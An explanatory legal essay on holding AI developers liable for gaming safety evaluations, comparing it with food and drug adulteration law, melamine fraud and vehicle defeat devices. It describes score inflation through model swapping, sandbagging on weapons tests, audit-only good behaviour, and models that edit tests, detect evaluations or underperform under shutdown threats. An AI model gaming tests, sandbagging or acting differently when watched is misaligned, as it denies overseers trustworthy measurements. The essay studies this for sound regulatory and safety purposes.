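# Legal liability for AI developers who deliberately game safety evaluations

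## How a developer can game a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can or will do. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A developer games an evaluation when it makes the result look better or safer than the model's behaviour in use justifies. Food and drug law has dealt with a similar problem for well over a century, because a dairy that waters its milk also has a reason to doctor it so that it still passes inspection. Whether rules written for milk and medicines could apply to AI developers depends first on what gaming an evaluation involves in practice.

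### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Much safety testing happens inside the company that built the model. Before Meta released Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant, its staff tested whether the model could help make a chemical or biological weapon, attack computer systems or escape human control. They published the results in April 2026 in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. They could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute materially to a chemical or biological attack, so they put it in Meta's "high risk" category. Under Meta's rules, the company could then release the model only if safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and released it.

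OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and risks, similarly rates the model "Critical" for cyber capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model and closer monitoring. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. OpenAI reported that this monitoring takes significant computing power. Because such safeguards cost money, a developer has a financial reason to prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

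Outsiders also run tests. Contractors such as Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, examine models for the companies that make them. Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has measured how readily several of Anthropic's models carry on with sabotage. There are also public leaderboards, such as LMArena (now called Arena), where visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. No release depends on a leaderboard score, but the score may affect sales. Software developers look to benchmarks (standard tests with a published score) when they choose a model, as The Verge noted in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

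### Three kinds of conduct

The most familiar way to game a test is to push the score up. A developer can train the model on the test's own questions, submit a special version that it does not intend to sell, or test many versions in private and publish only the best result. The last method inflates the score even if all the versions are equally strong. Suppose that each measured score equals the model's true strength plus a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. A single measurement is right on average, but the best of ten measurements of the same model is about 1.5σ too high on average.

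*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applied this reasoning to LMArena, which at the time let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the one they liked. In the paper's simulations, testing ten private variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning roughly 64% of head-to-head votes. The researchers then entered multiple variants on the real site and found an advantage even when the underlying models were identical or nearly so. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries of the policy during the study period.

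A developer can also conceal a dangerous capability by lowering its model's test scores. For example, a developer that expects a biology test to put its new model in the high-risk category could train the model to get those questions wrong and leave its other abilities alone. Researchers call this sandbagging, which means scoring below true ability on a test, whether the developer or the model itself brings this about. Sandbagging can be so selective that a general-knowledge score doesn't reveal it. When Meta's staff told Muse Spark to do badly on chemical and biological questions and normally on general knowledge, the first score fell by about 32 percentage points and the second by less than half a point. The same instruction lowered the chemical and biological score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by about 41 points and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 33.

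An easier way to get a low score is to leave the model unchanged and skimp on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, better instructions and repeated attempts. Deliberate skimping would be hard to tell apart from ordinary haste.

The remaining kind of conduct is to train a model to behave well only under audit. A company could reward its model for refusing dangerous requests whenever the conversation looks like an auditor's, and reward it for helpfulness the rest of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, borrows a name for this from vehicle emissions law, where a defeat device is a component that weakens pollution controls in normal driving though the vehicle passes the official test. Ferrara's version for AI has three conditions. Some feature of the input must distinguish tests from ordinary use. The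 model's behaviour must change with that feature, without the model or its operator declaring it. And the change must pay off on the test's stated pass criterion φ, so that

E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0,

where E is the average result in each setting and Δ is the size of the gap.

Ferrara's account covers sandbagging, where the score in the test is lower than the score in use, because it separates a test's stated criterion from its purpose. If the stated criterion is "safe enough to release", a sandbagging model passes a weapons test by scoring low, which defeats the test's purpose of measuring what the model can do. A rule that banned only inflated scores would therefore catch a developer who trains on the test questions but miss one who hides a weapons capability. A model that behaves well only during audits can score higher or lower than it would in use, depending on whether the test counts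 refusals or harmful answers.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In the best-known example of a developer gaming a public test, the developer entered one model and released another. That test measured how much people liked a chatbot's answers, but the same tactic would work just as well on a safety test.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (ELO is a rating system from chess; a model's rating rises as it wins votes.) That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

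Meta's score of 1417 on LMArena came from a different version of Maverick than the ordinary one people could download. Researchers who went through Meta's documentation found that the company had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which appeared on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

LMArena responded two days after the release in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher. It said that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what LMArena expected from companies, and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and said it was changing its policies. According to The Decoder (2025), the comparisons showed that the experimental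 model won votes with longer and more heavily formatted answers. The downloadable Maverick did much worse, ranking 32nd according to the blog post *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Its spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice president of generative AI, said a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions was "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to implementations that still needed stabilising.

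In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview with Patel, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top. He said the released version, which by Patel's account ranked 35th by then, had no such tuning. He offered this as a reason not to take such benchmarks too seriously. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit." LeCun also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which would mean the problem went beyond LMArena.

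Meta broke no explicit LMArena rule, and it used the word "experimental" in the same sentence as the score. Still, a reader who sees 1417 next to the name Maverick will assume that the downloadable model performs that well. Willison, who follows these models for a living, missed the qualification. He told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had earned it. Ferrara counts the case as a defeat device, with the routing of LMArena's queries to the special version as the trigger. That seems a stretch, because Ferrara's definition requires an undeclared switch and Meta had partly declared this one.

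LMArena has since closed part of the gap. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force in April 2026, requires a company that wants an early score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Companies may still test several variants in private, but Arena now marks a score from such testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. The written confirmation is probably the more important change legally, because a company that swaps models now has to sign a false statement to do it, whereas in 2025 Meta could say that it had read the policy differently.

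### Gaming that a model learns unprompted

Meta's staff chose which version of Maverick to enter, but a model can also learn to exploit loopholes without anyone deciding that it should. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If a task has a loophole, training can strengthen the use of it, and the habit can carry over into tests.

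In late 2025, NIST, the US government's standards agency, collected examples of models cheating on evaluations. The evaluation group METR saw models edit the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. Scale AI, which also evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet, and their performance dropped by about 15% when it blocked the website that hosted many of the answers. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. NIST counts behavior as cheating if it keeps an evaluation from measuring what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model "understood" the rules. That definition is sensible for measurement, but it will not help a court decide whom to blame.

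A subtler problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can look for passages where the model identifies the situation as a test. Meta's report and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* both state that Apollo found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. In its reasoning, Muse Spark often labelled scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo, and gave being tested as a reason for behaving well.

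Meta then checked whether this had distorted its own results. Across its behavioural tests, the model's reasoning showed some suspicion of a test in 10.9% of samples. The average was 17.6% on well-known public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had never discussed publicly. The model may have picked up descriptions of the public benchmarks from its training data, and the internal scenarios may also have been more realistic. In 3 of 20 evaluations, the model scored significantly better when its reasoning showed suspicion, and in none did it score significantly worse. On a test of whether it declines to answer unanswerable questions, it was right in 82% of the samples that showed suspicion and 57% of the others. Meta found no such effect in the tests of dangerous capabilities on which the release depended.

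Meta acknowledged the limits of these figures. Suspicious and unsuspicious runs may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. The counts are also a lower bound, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

Meta also tested whether Muse Spark would sandbag without being told to. It told the model that earlier versions had been terminated for showing too much expertise and that it would be shut down if it crossed the threshold. Scores on the chemical and biological tests fell by about 4 points on average, compared with 32 points when the model was directly instructed to fail. The drop was significant in two of the six question sets. Apollo found a higher rate of underperformance, 32%, in a setup that spelled out how scores would affect deployment. Meta did not find sufficient evidence of sandbagging under normal test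 conditions.

Anthropic wrote that its Sonnet 5 model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and it mentioned "some concerning hints" of the same kind in its report on Opus 4.8. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo saw evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a model's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra can sandbag without detection in adversarial tests, though largely when testers instruct it to evade the monitors.

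All this makes good results harder to interpret. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on more than 1,000 scenarios designed to bring out deception, gaming and similar behaviour. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from about 14% to 73%, and newer generations did much better than older ones. The newer models may be safer, but they may also be better at recognising a test, a possibility Kumarage and colleagues take seriously.

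What a developer causes is not always easy to separate from what a model learns. Test questions can end up in training data without anyone intending it, because companies copy large parts of the internet. Ferrara classifies this as "engineered (incidental)". A developer might also produce a test-aware model unintentionally, learn from its contractor that it has done so, and rely on the flattering results anyway. How much such a developer must know before the law treats its conduct as deliberate is a question about intent.

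### How much deliberate concealment is there?

None of the cases above shows a developer deliberately hiding a dangerous capability from a safety tester. In the Maverick case, the developer raised a score on a test unrelated to danger. The large drops on weapons questions came from researchers who told models to fail to see whether they could. The other cases involve behaviour that models learned in training. Concealment is therefore technically easy and financially advantageous for a developer, but there is little evidence that any developer has done it.

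The published reports contain some evidence against concealment, since Meta and OpenAI both disclosed results that a company hiding risks would presumably have left out. Meta rated its own model high risk before safeguards and published an embarrassing finding by its contractor. OpenAI gave its flagship product the worst cyber rating it had given any model it released.

Outsiders would find little evidence of successful concealment, because the developer holds the model, the training records and usually the model's full reasoning. Meta could not compare Muse Spark's evaluation awareness with that of rival models because the rivals do not share their models' complete reasoning. The problem with Maverick's score came to light because anyone could download the released model and check it against the score. A company that gives customers access to its model only through its own servers does not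 face the same risk of discovery.

### Some legal vocabulary

Applying food and drug law here requires a few legal terms, which the watered milk can illustrate. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (FDCA), a food or drug is adulterated if its content, quality or production meets any of a list of forbidden conditions. Adulteration is a status of the product, so the milk is adulterated no matter who watered it or why. Strict liability means that a court can hold the dairy responsible without proof that anyone there knew about the water, wanted it or was careless. Other offences require proof of intent, for instance that the manager doctored the milk to fool the inspector. The burden of proof determines who must convince the court and how thoroughly. In an American criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the side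 bringing the claim need only show that its version is more likely true than not. Civil liability leads to compensation, money penalties or a court order to stop selling. Criminal liability means a conviction, followed by a fine or prison. A dairy can face both kinds of liability for the same milk.

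## Products made to pass the test

Section 342(b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code contains the FDCA's rules on watered milk and similar ways of cheating food buyers. The rules apply whether or not the food also harms anyone's health. Lawyers call a violation economic adulteration.

### What makes a food adulterated

A food is adulterated under section 342(b) in any of these cases:

- Someone has left out or removed some or all of a "valuable constituent", such as the cream in whole milk.
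- Someone has replaced the food, wholly or partly, with another substance.
- "[D]amage or inferiority has been concealed in any manner".
- Someone has added a substance that increases the food's bulk or weight, lowers its quality or strength, or makes it "appear better or of greater value than it is".

A single trick can fall under several of these clauses. Watering milk replaces part of the milk and adds bulk, and adding dye to hide the thinness conceals inferiority.

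This paragraph of the statute describes the condition of the food, without mentioning who caused it or what the seller knew or wanted. Congress did mention intent elsewhere in the same section, under which food is adulterated if it has been "intentionally subjected to radiation" without permission. Although "concealed" sounds deliberate, a dye hides thin milk even if the shopkeeper who sells it has never heard of the dye.

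Congress widened the concealment clause in 1938 to cover concealment "in any manner". Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, concealment counted only if the seller had mixed, coloured, powdered, coated or stained the food. *The Food and Drug Administration and the Economic Adulteration of Foods* (Forte, 1966) recounts that the 1906 Act also exempted harmless mixtures sold under their own "distinctive name". One manufacturer used the name Bred Spred for a product that looked and tasted like jam but contained little fruit. The government brought three reported seizure cases against it and lost them all. Congress repealed the exemption in 1938 as well.

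A rule on AI that listed forbidden techniques, such as training on the test questions, would go out of date as soon as a developer found another one. The phrase "in any manner" also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

An honest label does not usually make an adulterated food legal either. Forte explains that many people buy food by its appearance without reading the details, and that the label can get lost further down the chain of sale. In a 1947 case about coloured mineral oil for popcorn, the court noted that the popcorn reached the customer with no list of ingredients. AI models have a similar supply chain. Someone who uses an app built on a company's model will probably never see the company's description of its tests, so they would miss a note like Meta's "experimental".

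Classifying a product as adulterated also has practical consequences. When Forte wrote, the government could seize many lots of adulterated food at once without going to court first. It could normally make only one seizure of misbranded food, meaning food with a false or deficient label, until it had won a judgment. Owners could generally relabel and sell misbranded food, but they usually had to reprocess or destroy adulterated food. For AI, the equivalent would be an order to withdraw a model until the developer had retrained it. That could work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

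### Drugs and their official tests

Drug law relies more heavily on testing. Under section 351 of the U.S. Code, a drug sold under a name in an official compendium of drug standards, chiefly the United States Pharmacopoeia, is adulterated if its strength differs from the compendium's standard or its quality or purity falls below it. The compendium's own tests determine whether the drug meets the standard. Any other drug is adulterated if it falls short of the strength, purity or quality it "purports or is represented to possess", so the maker's own claims become the standard.

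Again, the definition does not depend on the seller's state of mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has model wording for these charges. For compendium drugs, FDA officials allege that the drug falls below the standard "because it fails the official" test, and they name the test.

When the law relies on an official test, a manufacturer can design a product to pass it. Congress addressed this in two ways. First, if the health secretary judges a test insufficient, the secretary must tell the body that revises the compendium. If that body does not fix the test within a reasonable time, the secretary must prescribe a better one by regulation. Second, a separate clause makes a drug adulterated if someone has substituted another substance for it, and that clause does not depend on any particular test.

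Drug law has an exception that food law lacks, which allows a compendium drug to differ from the standard if the label plainly states the difference. This seems reasonable for a drug, because a doctor or pharmacist can read the label and adjust the dose. It is a poor fit for a dangerous AI model, because the people at risk may be neither its buyers nor its users.

### How melamine passed for protein

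Milk adulterated with melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is a clear modern example of a product made to pass a test. Laboratories commonly estimate protein by the Kjeldahl method, which measures total nitrogen. *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Milk* (Čalopek, Bilandžić and colleagues, 2025) explains that melamine raises the protein estimate because it is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight.

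The arithmetic is simple. For milk, the laboratory multiplies the nitrogen by 6.38 to get protein. One gram of melamine therefore adds

0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25 grams of apparent protein.

Suppose a dairy has 1,000 kilograms of milk with 3.0% protein, or 30 grams per kilogram. It adds 200 kilograms of water, which lowers the protein to 2.5%, or 25 grams per kilogram. Each gram of melamine registers as 4.25 grams of protein in the laboratory's test, so the dairy can hide the missing 5 grams by adding about 1.2 grams of melamine per kilogram. The laboratory then reports 3.0%, and the dairy has a fifth more milk to sell.

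#### The pet food case

The first U.S. scandal over this trick involved pet food. ChemNutra, a Las Vegas importer, bought more than 800 metric tons of wheat gluten from China in late 2006 and early 2007. Wheat gluten is a protein powder that thickens the gravy in pet food. The shipments were labeled as at least 75% protein, but they contained melamine. In 2007 pet food makers recalled more than 150 brands after cats and dogs developed kidney failure. Owners reported the deaths of about 1,950 cats and 2,200 dogs, but the true number is unknown because there was no national system for counting the deaths.

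A grand jury indicted ChemNutra and its owners, Sally and Stephen Miller, in February 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charges filed in pet food case*, the US attorney, John Wood, alleged that they knew the exporter had used a wrong product code to avoid inspection in China, and that they had not told their customers. He did not allege that they knew about the melamine. He explained that "to convict, we don't have to show that they knew", because a seller is responsible for what is in its product. The Chinese manufacturer and exporter faced felony charges of intent to defraud and mislead.

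The Millers and their company pleaded guilty in June 2009 to one count each of selling adulterated food and selling misbranded food, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri announced in *Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food* (2009). They admitted, in words close to those of section 342(b), that melamine had replaced some of the protein and made the gluten appear better or more valuable than it was.

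The sentences were light. The owners each received three years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and the company was fined $25,000, according to ICE, the customs and immigration agency that investigated the case with the FDA. The court ordered no further compensation because a related civil suit had already settled for $24 million. In a statement on GlobeNewswire, *Sentencing for ChemNutra Over Misdemeanor Violations in Melamine Litigation* (2010), the company maintained that it could not have known its suppliers had avoided inspection.

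If AI law adopted this definition unchanged, a company that built a product on another developer's model would be in ChemNutra's position, selling something with a hidden defect that it did not create and might be unable to find. That may be a good reason to limit the rule to whoever trained the model, at least where the penalty is criminal.

#### The milk case

The milk scandal in China became public in September 2008. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) describes how melamine was added to diluted raw milk at the stations that collected it from farms. Infants who drank formula made from the milk developed kidney stones. The International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) reports an estimated 294,000 illnesses, 51,900 hospitalisations and at least six deaths.

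Chinese courts tried 21 people. Zhang Yujun had made 776 tons of "protein powder" containing melamine, and Geng Jinping had added 434 kilograms of such powder to about 900 tons of milk (Zhu and Cui, 2009, *Two get death in tainted milk case*). Even if Geng's powder had been pure melamine, it would have added only about half a gram per kilogram of milk, enough to disguise about 7% added water. Both men received death sentences, and China executed them in November 2009, Zhang for "endangering public safety by dangerous means" and Geng for producing and selling toxic food (Blanchard, *China executes two for tainted milk scandal*).

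The main buyer was Sanlu, then the country's leading maker of baby milk. The court sentenced its former chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, to life in prison because she had failed to stop production and sales after learning of the contamination, although she had not added anything to the milk herself. Sanlu, by then bankrupt, was fined more than 49 million yuan ($7.2 million). Blanchard reported that Sanlu officials knew of the problem by early August 2008, about six weeks before the public heard of it.

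The penalties in the two countries differed enormously, but so did the harm and what the defendants knew, so the penalties are weak evidence of which legal system is stricter. The American case is the more useful precedent here because the prosecutor could prove adulteration from the contents of the gluten alone.

#### Better tests

A different kind of test can expose this sort of fraud. The study *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed* describes two protein concentrates for animal feed, one from peas and one from rice, declared to contain at least 45% and 60% protein respectively. The nitrogen test confirmed the high readings, but when the researchers measured amino acids, the building blocks of protein, they found far too few to account for the nitrogen. The two results agree in ordinary soya and potato protein.

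Regulators also limit melamine itself. In China and the United States, the limit is 1 milligram per kilogram in infant formula and 2.5 milligrams per kilogram in other dairy products, according to Čalopek and colleagues. The watered milk in the example above would contain about 480 times the higher limit. The limits are above zero because traces of melamine can get into food from packaging and kitchenware. A test for melamine is very sensitive, but it would miss a different nitrogen-rich chemical. The amino-acid test would probably catch that too, because it measures something much closer to what the buyer is paying for.

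A similar problem was discovered in 2008 with heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Some batches contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance similar enough to heparin to pass the official tests of the time. Patients had severe reactions and some died. The United States Pharmacopeia then added tests to its heparin standard that could tell the two substances apart. The separate clause on substitution was important because the contaminated batches could meet the earlier compendium standard.

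### Defeat devices in cars

The diesel cars that Volkswagen sold with cheating software are a closer parallel than milk to an AI model that recognises an audit, because the cars behaved differently when tested. Official emissions tests are done on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while staying in place. As Ferrara recounts, Volkswagen's software detected the test and adjusted the engine to produce less pollution. Emissions were substantially higher on the road.

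Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation in 2015, and the company later settled with the Justice Department.

Ferrara describes a defeat device as a component that detects test conditions and changes how the car runs. The US and EU definitions are broader. Under both, the central question is whether a component makes the pollution controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the software detected the test, although such proof would make the case very strong.

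Some switching is legitimate, because an engine may need to reduce its pollution controls briefly to start or to avoid damage. A manufacturer that wants US approval therefore has to tell the EPA about any such switching and justify it. Disclosure alone does not make the switching lawful, and a manufacturer that admitted to turning off its pollution controls merely to save fuel would be unlikely to get approval.

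This combination of disclosure and justification would suit AI better than the labelling exception for drugs. Developers have some good reasons to make a model behave differently in a test. They may remove safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do, or give it fake tools so that it can't cause real damage. A rule could allow such differences if the developer told the tester about them in advance and explained why they were necessary.

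### Applying the definitions to AI

A language model is not food, so no prosecutor could use section 342(b) against its developer. A legislature would have to write a similar definition for AI. Ferrara's three conditions, set out earlier, provide a rough draft: a feature that distinguishes tests from use, an undeclared change in behaviour that depends on it, and a better result in the test. Like the definition of adulteration, they describe the product, and the developer's intent is not an element.

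Ferrara also classifies devices by origin. A device is "engineered" if someone installed it and "emergent" if it arose in training without anyone installing it. Of the 30 documented cases he collected, 19 are emergent. He chose the cases to illustrate different types, and many come from experiments, so that figure is a poor guide to how common emergent devices are among commercial models. Still, the cases suggest that a law limited to deliberate installation would leave out much of the behaviour that worries researchers. Ferrara recognises that holding operators responsible for emergent devices raises a difficult legal question, which he leaves for later work.

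The definitions cover some of the kinds of score inflation described earlier, but not others. Training on the test questions meets Ferrara's definition, because the model does better on questions it has memorised than on new ones of the same kind. Submitting a special version for testing resembles substitution in food law, since the buyer gets something other than what the tester examined. The clause on missing constituents would cover a developer that tested its model with a safety filter and sold it without one.

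Publishing only the best of many private results falls outside both definitions, because the version that scored best behaves the same in the test and in use. The appropriate charge would be making a misleading statement about the product.

Sandbagging on a weapons test falls within Ferrara's definition, but it resembles concealed inferiority only if the law treats a dangerous ability as a defect. Food law doesn't clearly support that treatment, because there inferiority means worse value for the buyer, and a model with more knowledge of biology is arguably a better product for most customers. A statute for AI would have to define inferiority by the risk to other people as well as value to the buyer.

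Neither definition covers a developer that makes only a half-hearted effort to elicit a model's capabilities, because the developer has not changed the model. A more persistent tester could get a higher score from the same product. To cover this case, lawmakers would need a rule about how to carry out the test.

A model that its developer trained to behave well only during audits fits Ferrara's definition most easily. It would also be adulterated under an AI version of the concealment clause, because its behaviour in the audit hides how it acts at other times.

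Taken literally, however, Ferrara's formal definition is far too broad. It requires only a measurable property π that differs in frequency between tests and use and goes along with different behaviour. Almost any model has such a property. Suppose a safety test is in English, many customers write in Swahili, and the model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili. This fits the definition because language distinguishes the test from use, the model's behaviour varies with language, nobody has declared language as a trigger, and the model scores better in the test. Ferrara means to exclude ordinary weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs, but the formula doesn't exclude this one.

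One fix would be for the tester to give the model the same request in the same language, with and without signs that it is part of a test, and to count only a difference between the two results. The Swahili problem would then not qualify as a defeat device. It would still be a serious safety failure, and a developer that knew about it and tested only in English might deserve punishment for that.

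### Safety training and training to the test

Any rule against gaming has to leave developers free to make their models safer. This is difficult because safety training, like gaming, is meant to improve the results of safety tests. Ferrara excludes an "honest safety filter" from his definition because the model refuses openly and because it refuses in ordinary use as well as in the test. The second reason is a sounder basis for a legal rule, since it depends on behaviour that a regulator can measure.

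Two developers could each have a model that scores 70% on a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge. Both retrain their models, and both scores fall to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The first developer has removed the knowledge, so its model does no better when a customer asks the same questions in ordinary conversation. The second has trained its model to fail only on questions that look like an exam, so customers still get the right answer 70% of the time. The test can't distinguish the two models, just as the nitrogen test couldn't distinguish protein from melamine, but asking the questions in another form can reveal the difference.

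Many real cases will probably be less clear-cut. Suppose training raises a model's refusal rate from 60% to 98% in the test and from 60% to 85% in use. The model is much safer than before, but the test now overstates its safety by 13 points. Ferrara's definition requires only a gap Δ greater than zero, so this model could count as a defeat device. A workable law would need a tolerance, like the limits for melamine. It should also let the developer keep the safer model on the market while correcting the published figure. Otherwise the law would discourage the training that made the model safer.

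A developer acting in good faith can still produce a test-dependent model. Ferrara argues that training on human ratings can favour test-dependent behaviour, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. He also cites experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted hidden behaviour in models, known as "sleeper agents". The behaviour survived further safety training, which could make it harder to detect. A definition based on the product would cover a model that became test-dependent through training done in good faith, and the developer's good faith would affect only the penalty.

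### What counts as pure?

One objection is that adulteration requires a standard of purity, and nobody can say what a language model ought to contain. Food law had much the same difficulty. Under the 1906 Act the government lost cases because it could not prove how much butterfat belongs in ice cream, or that grenadine syrup must contain pomegranate juice. Forte, who thought the 1938 wording "so broad that it cannot be taken literally", noted that courts were reluctant to punish people who could not tell in advance what was illegal. AI developers would certainly complain that they could not tell either.

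The leading case concerned Bireley's Orange Beverage, which was 87% water and 6% orange juice, with artificial colouring. The government wanted the jury to decide how much juice the drink appeared to contain, and to find it adulterated if the answer was more than 6%. In 1951 a federal appeals court rejected this approach as too speculative and ordered a new trial on whether ordinary consumers would confuse the drink with undiluted orange juice. A rule that an AI model must be "as safe as it seems" would be too speculative in the same way.

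Courts have accepted more definite standards. Popcorn oil had no fixed recipe, but the court in the popcorn case found that mineral oil was inferior to every oil sellers had previously used. Courts have also held foods to their own labels, as with a salad oil that was labeled as 25% olive oil but contained almost none. One court refused to hold a food to its ingredient list, but Forte thought the weight of authority was against that decision. He read the Bireley's decision as requiring only a reasonably definite and precise standard.

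A standard could be based on the developer's own test report. "Refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons" is at least as definite as "25% olive oil", and a tester can check whether the model does the same in use without deciding what an ideal model would look like. Drug law already works this way for products outside the compendium. Similarly, under section 351 of the U.S. Code, a medical device that its maker declares to meet a recognised standard is adulterated unless it meets that standard in every respect.

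However, a developer could avoid liability by claiming less. If a company reported only that it had "tested the model extensively", a court would have little to compare the model with. Food law dealt with vaguely described products partly through official standards of identity, which the 1938 Act allowed the government to set. Jam, for instance, had to contain 45% fruit. The AI equivalent would be a required test with a published method and pass mark, and a rule that the model must perform as well in use as it did on the test, within a stated tolerance.

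## Liability without fault for companies and managers

Sally and Stephen Miller pleaded guilty in the pet food case to a misdemeanour, a less serious offence than a felony. Prosecutors do not have to prove any mental state for this crime. A company can be convicted of it, and so can a manager who took no part in the violation and knew nothing about it.

### What the prosecutor has to prove

Section 331 of title 21 of the U.S. Code lists the acts that the FDCA prohibits, and it also prohibits causing them. The first is putting adulterated or misbranded food, drugs or other regulated products into interstate commerce. To convict a dairy of shipping watered milk, a prosecutor must prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

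1. The milk met one of the statutory definitions of adulterated food.
2. The dairy shipped it, handed it over for shipment or caused someone else to do so.
3. The shipment was part of trade between states.

The list does not include anyone's state of mind. Another clause of section 331 covers goods that become adulterated after interstate shipment while a business holds them for sale, as when rats get into a food warehouse.

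The maximum penalty in section 333 of the U.S. Code is a year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both. (A repeat offence, or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead, is a felony.) However, the general fines statute in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title raises the $1,000 limit to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation, or $250,000 and $500,000 if someone dies. A court may go higher, to twice the gain from the offence or twice the loss to others, unless calculating this would unduly complicate the sentencing. A company that made $50 million from an illegal product could therefore be fined $100 million. Managers generally have to pay their own fines, since the company may pay only if the court finds that state law expressly allows it.

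Crimes of this sort, which lawyers call public welfare offences, go back to the nineteenth century. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the egg producers DeCoster and DeCoster (2016) traced the history when they asked the Supreme Court to hear their case. In 1866 an English court upheld the conviction of a quarry owner whose workmen had thrown debris into a river without his knowledge and against his orders. The judges reasoned that the case was civil in substance because its purpose was to stop the nuisance. In 1918 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, upheld a fine on an employer whose subordinates had hired a child, but warned that he was not approving prison for such an offence.

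### Dotterweich and Park

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. The government charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the judge fined him $500 and put him on probation for 60 days. An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought only the company could commit the offence.

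In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that the law had traditionally treated everyone responsible for a misdemeanour as equally guilty. The offence therefore covered everyone who had a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment. Frankfurter accepted that this would be hard on some of them, but he thought Congress had preferred to burden people who could at least find out about the rules before trading, rather than the public, who were "wholly helpless". He left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees had a responsible share.

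Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly extended this crime to managers. His best evidence was that Congress had deleted a clause from early drafts of the 1938 Act that covered officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts. Frankfurter's opinion does not explain the deletion, and the rule he adopted is broader than the deleted clause.

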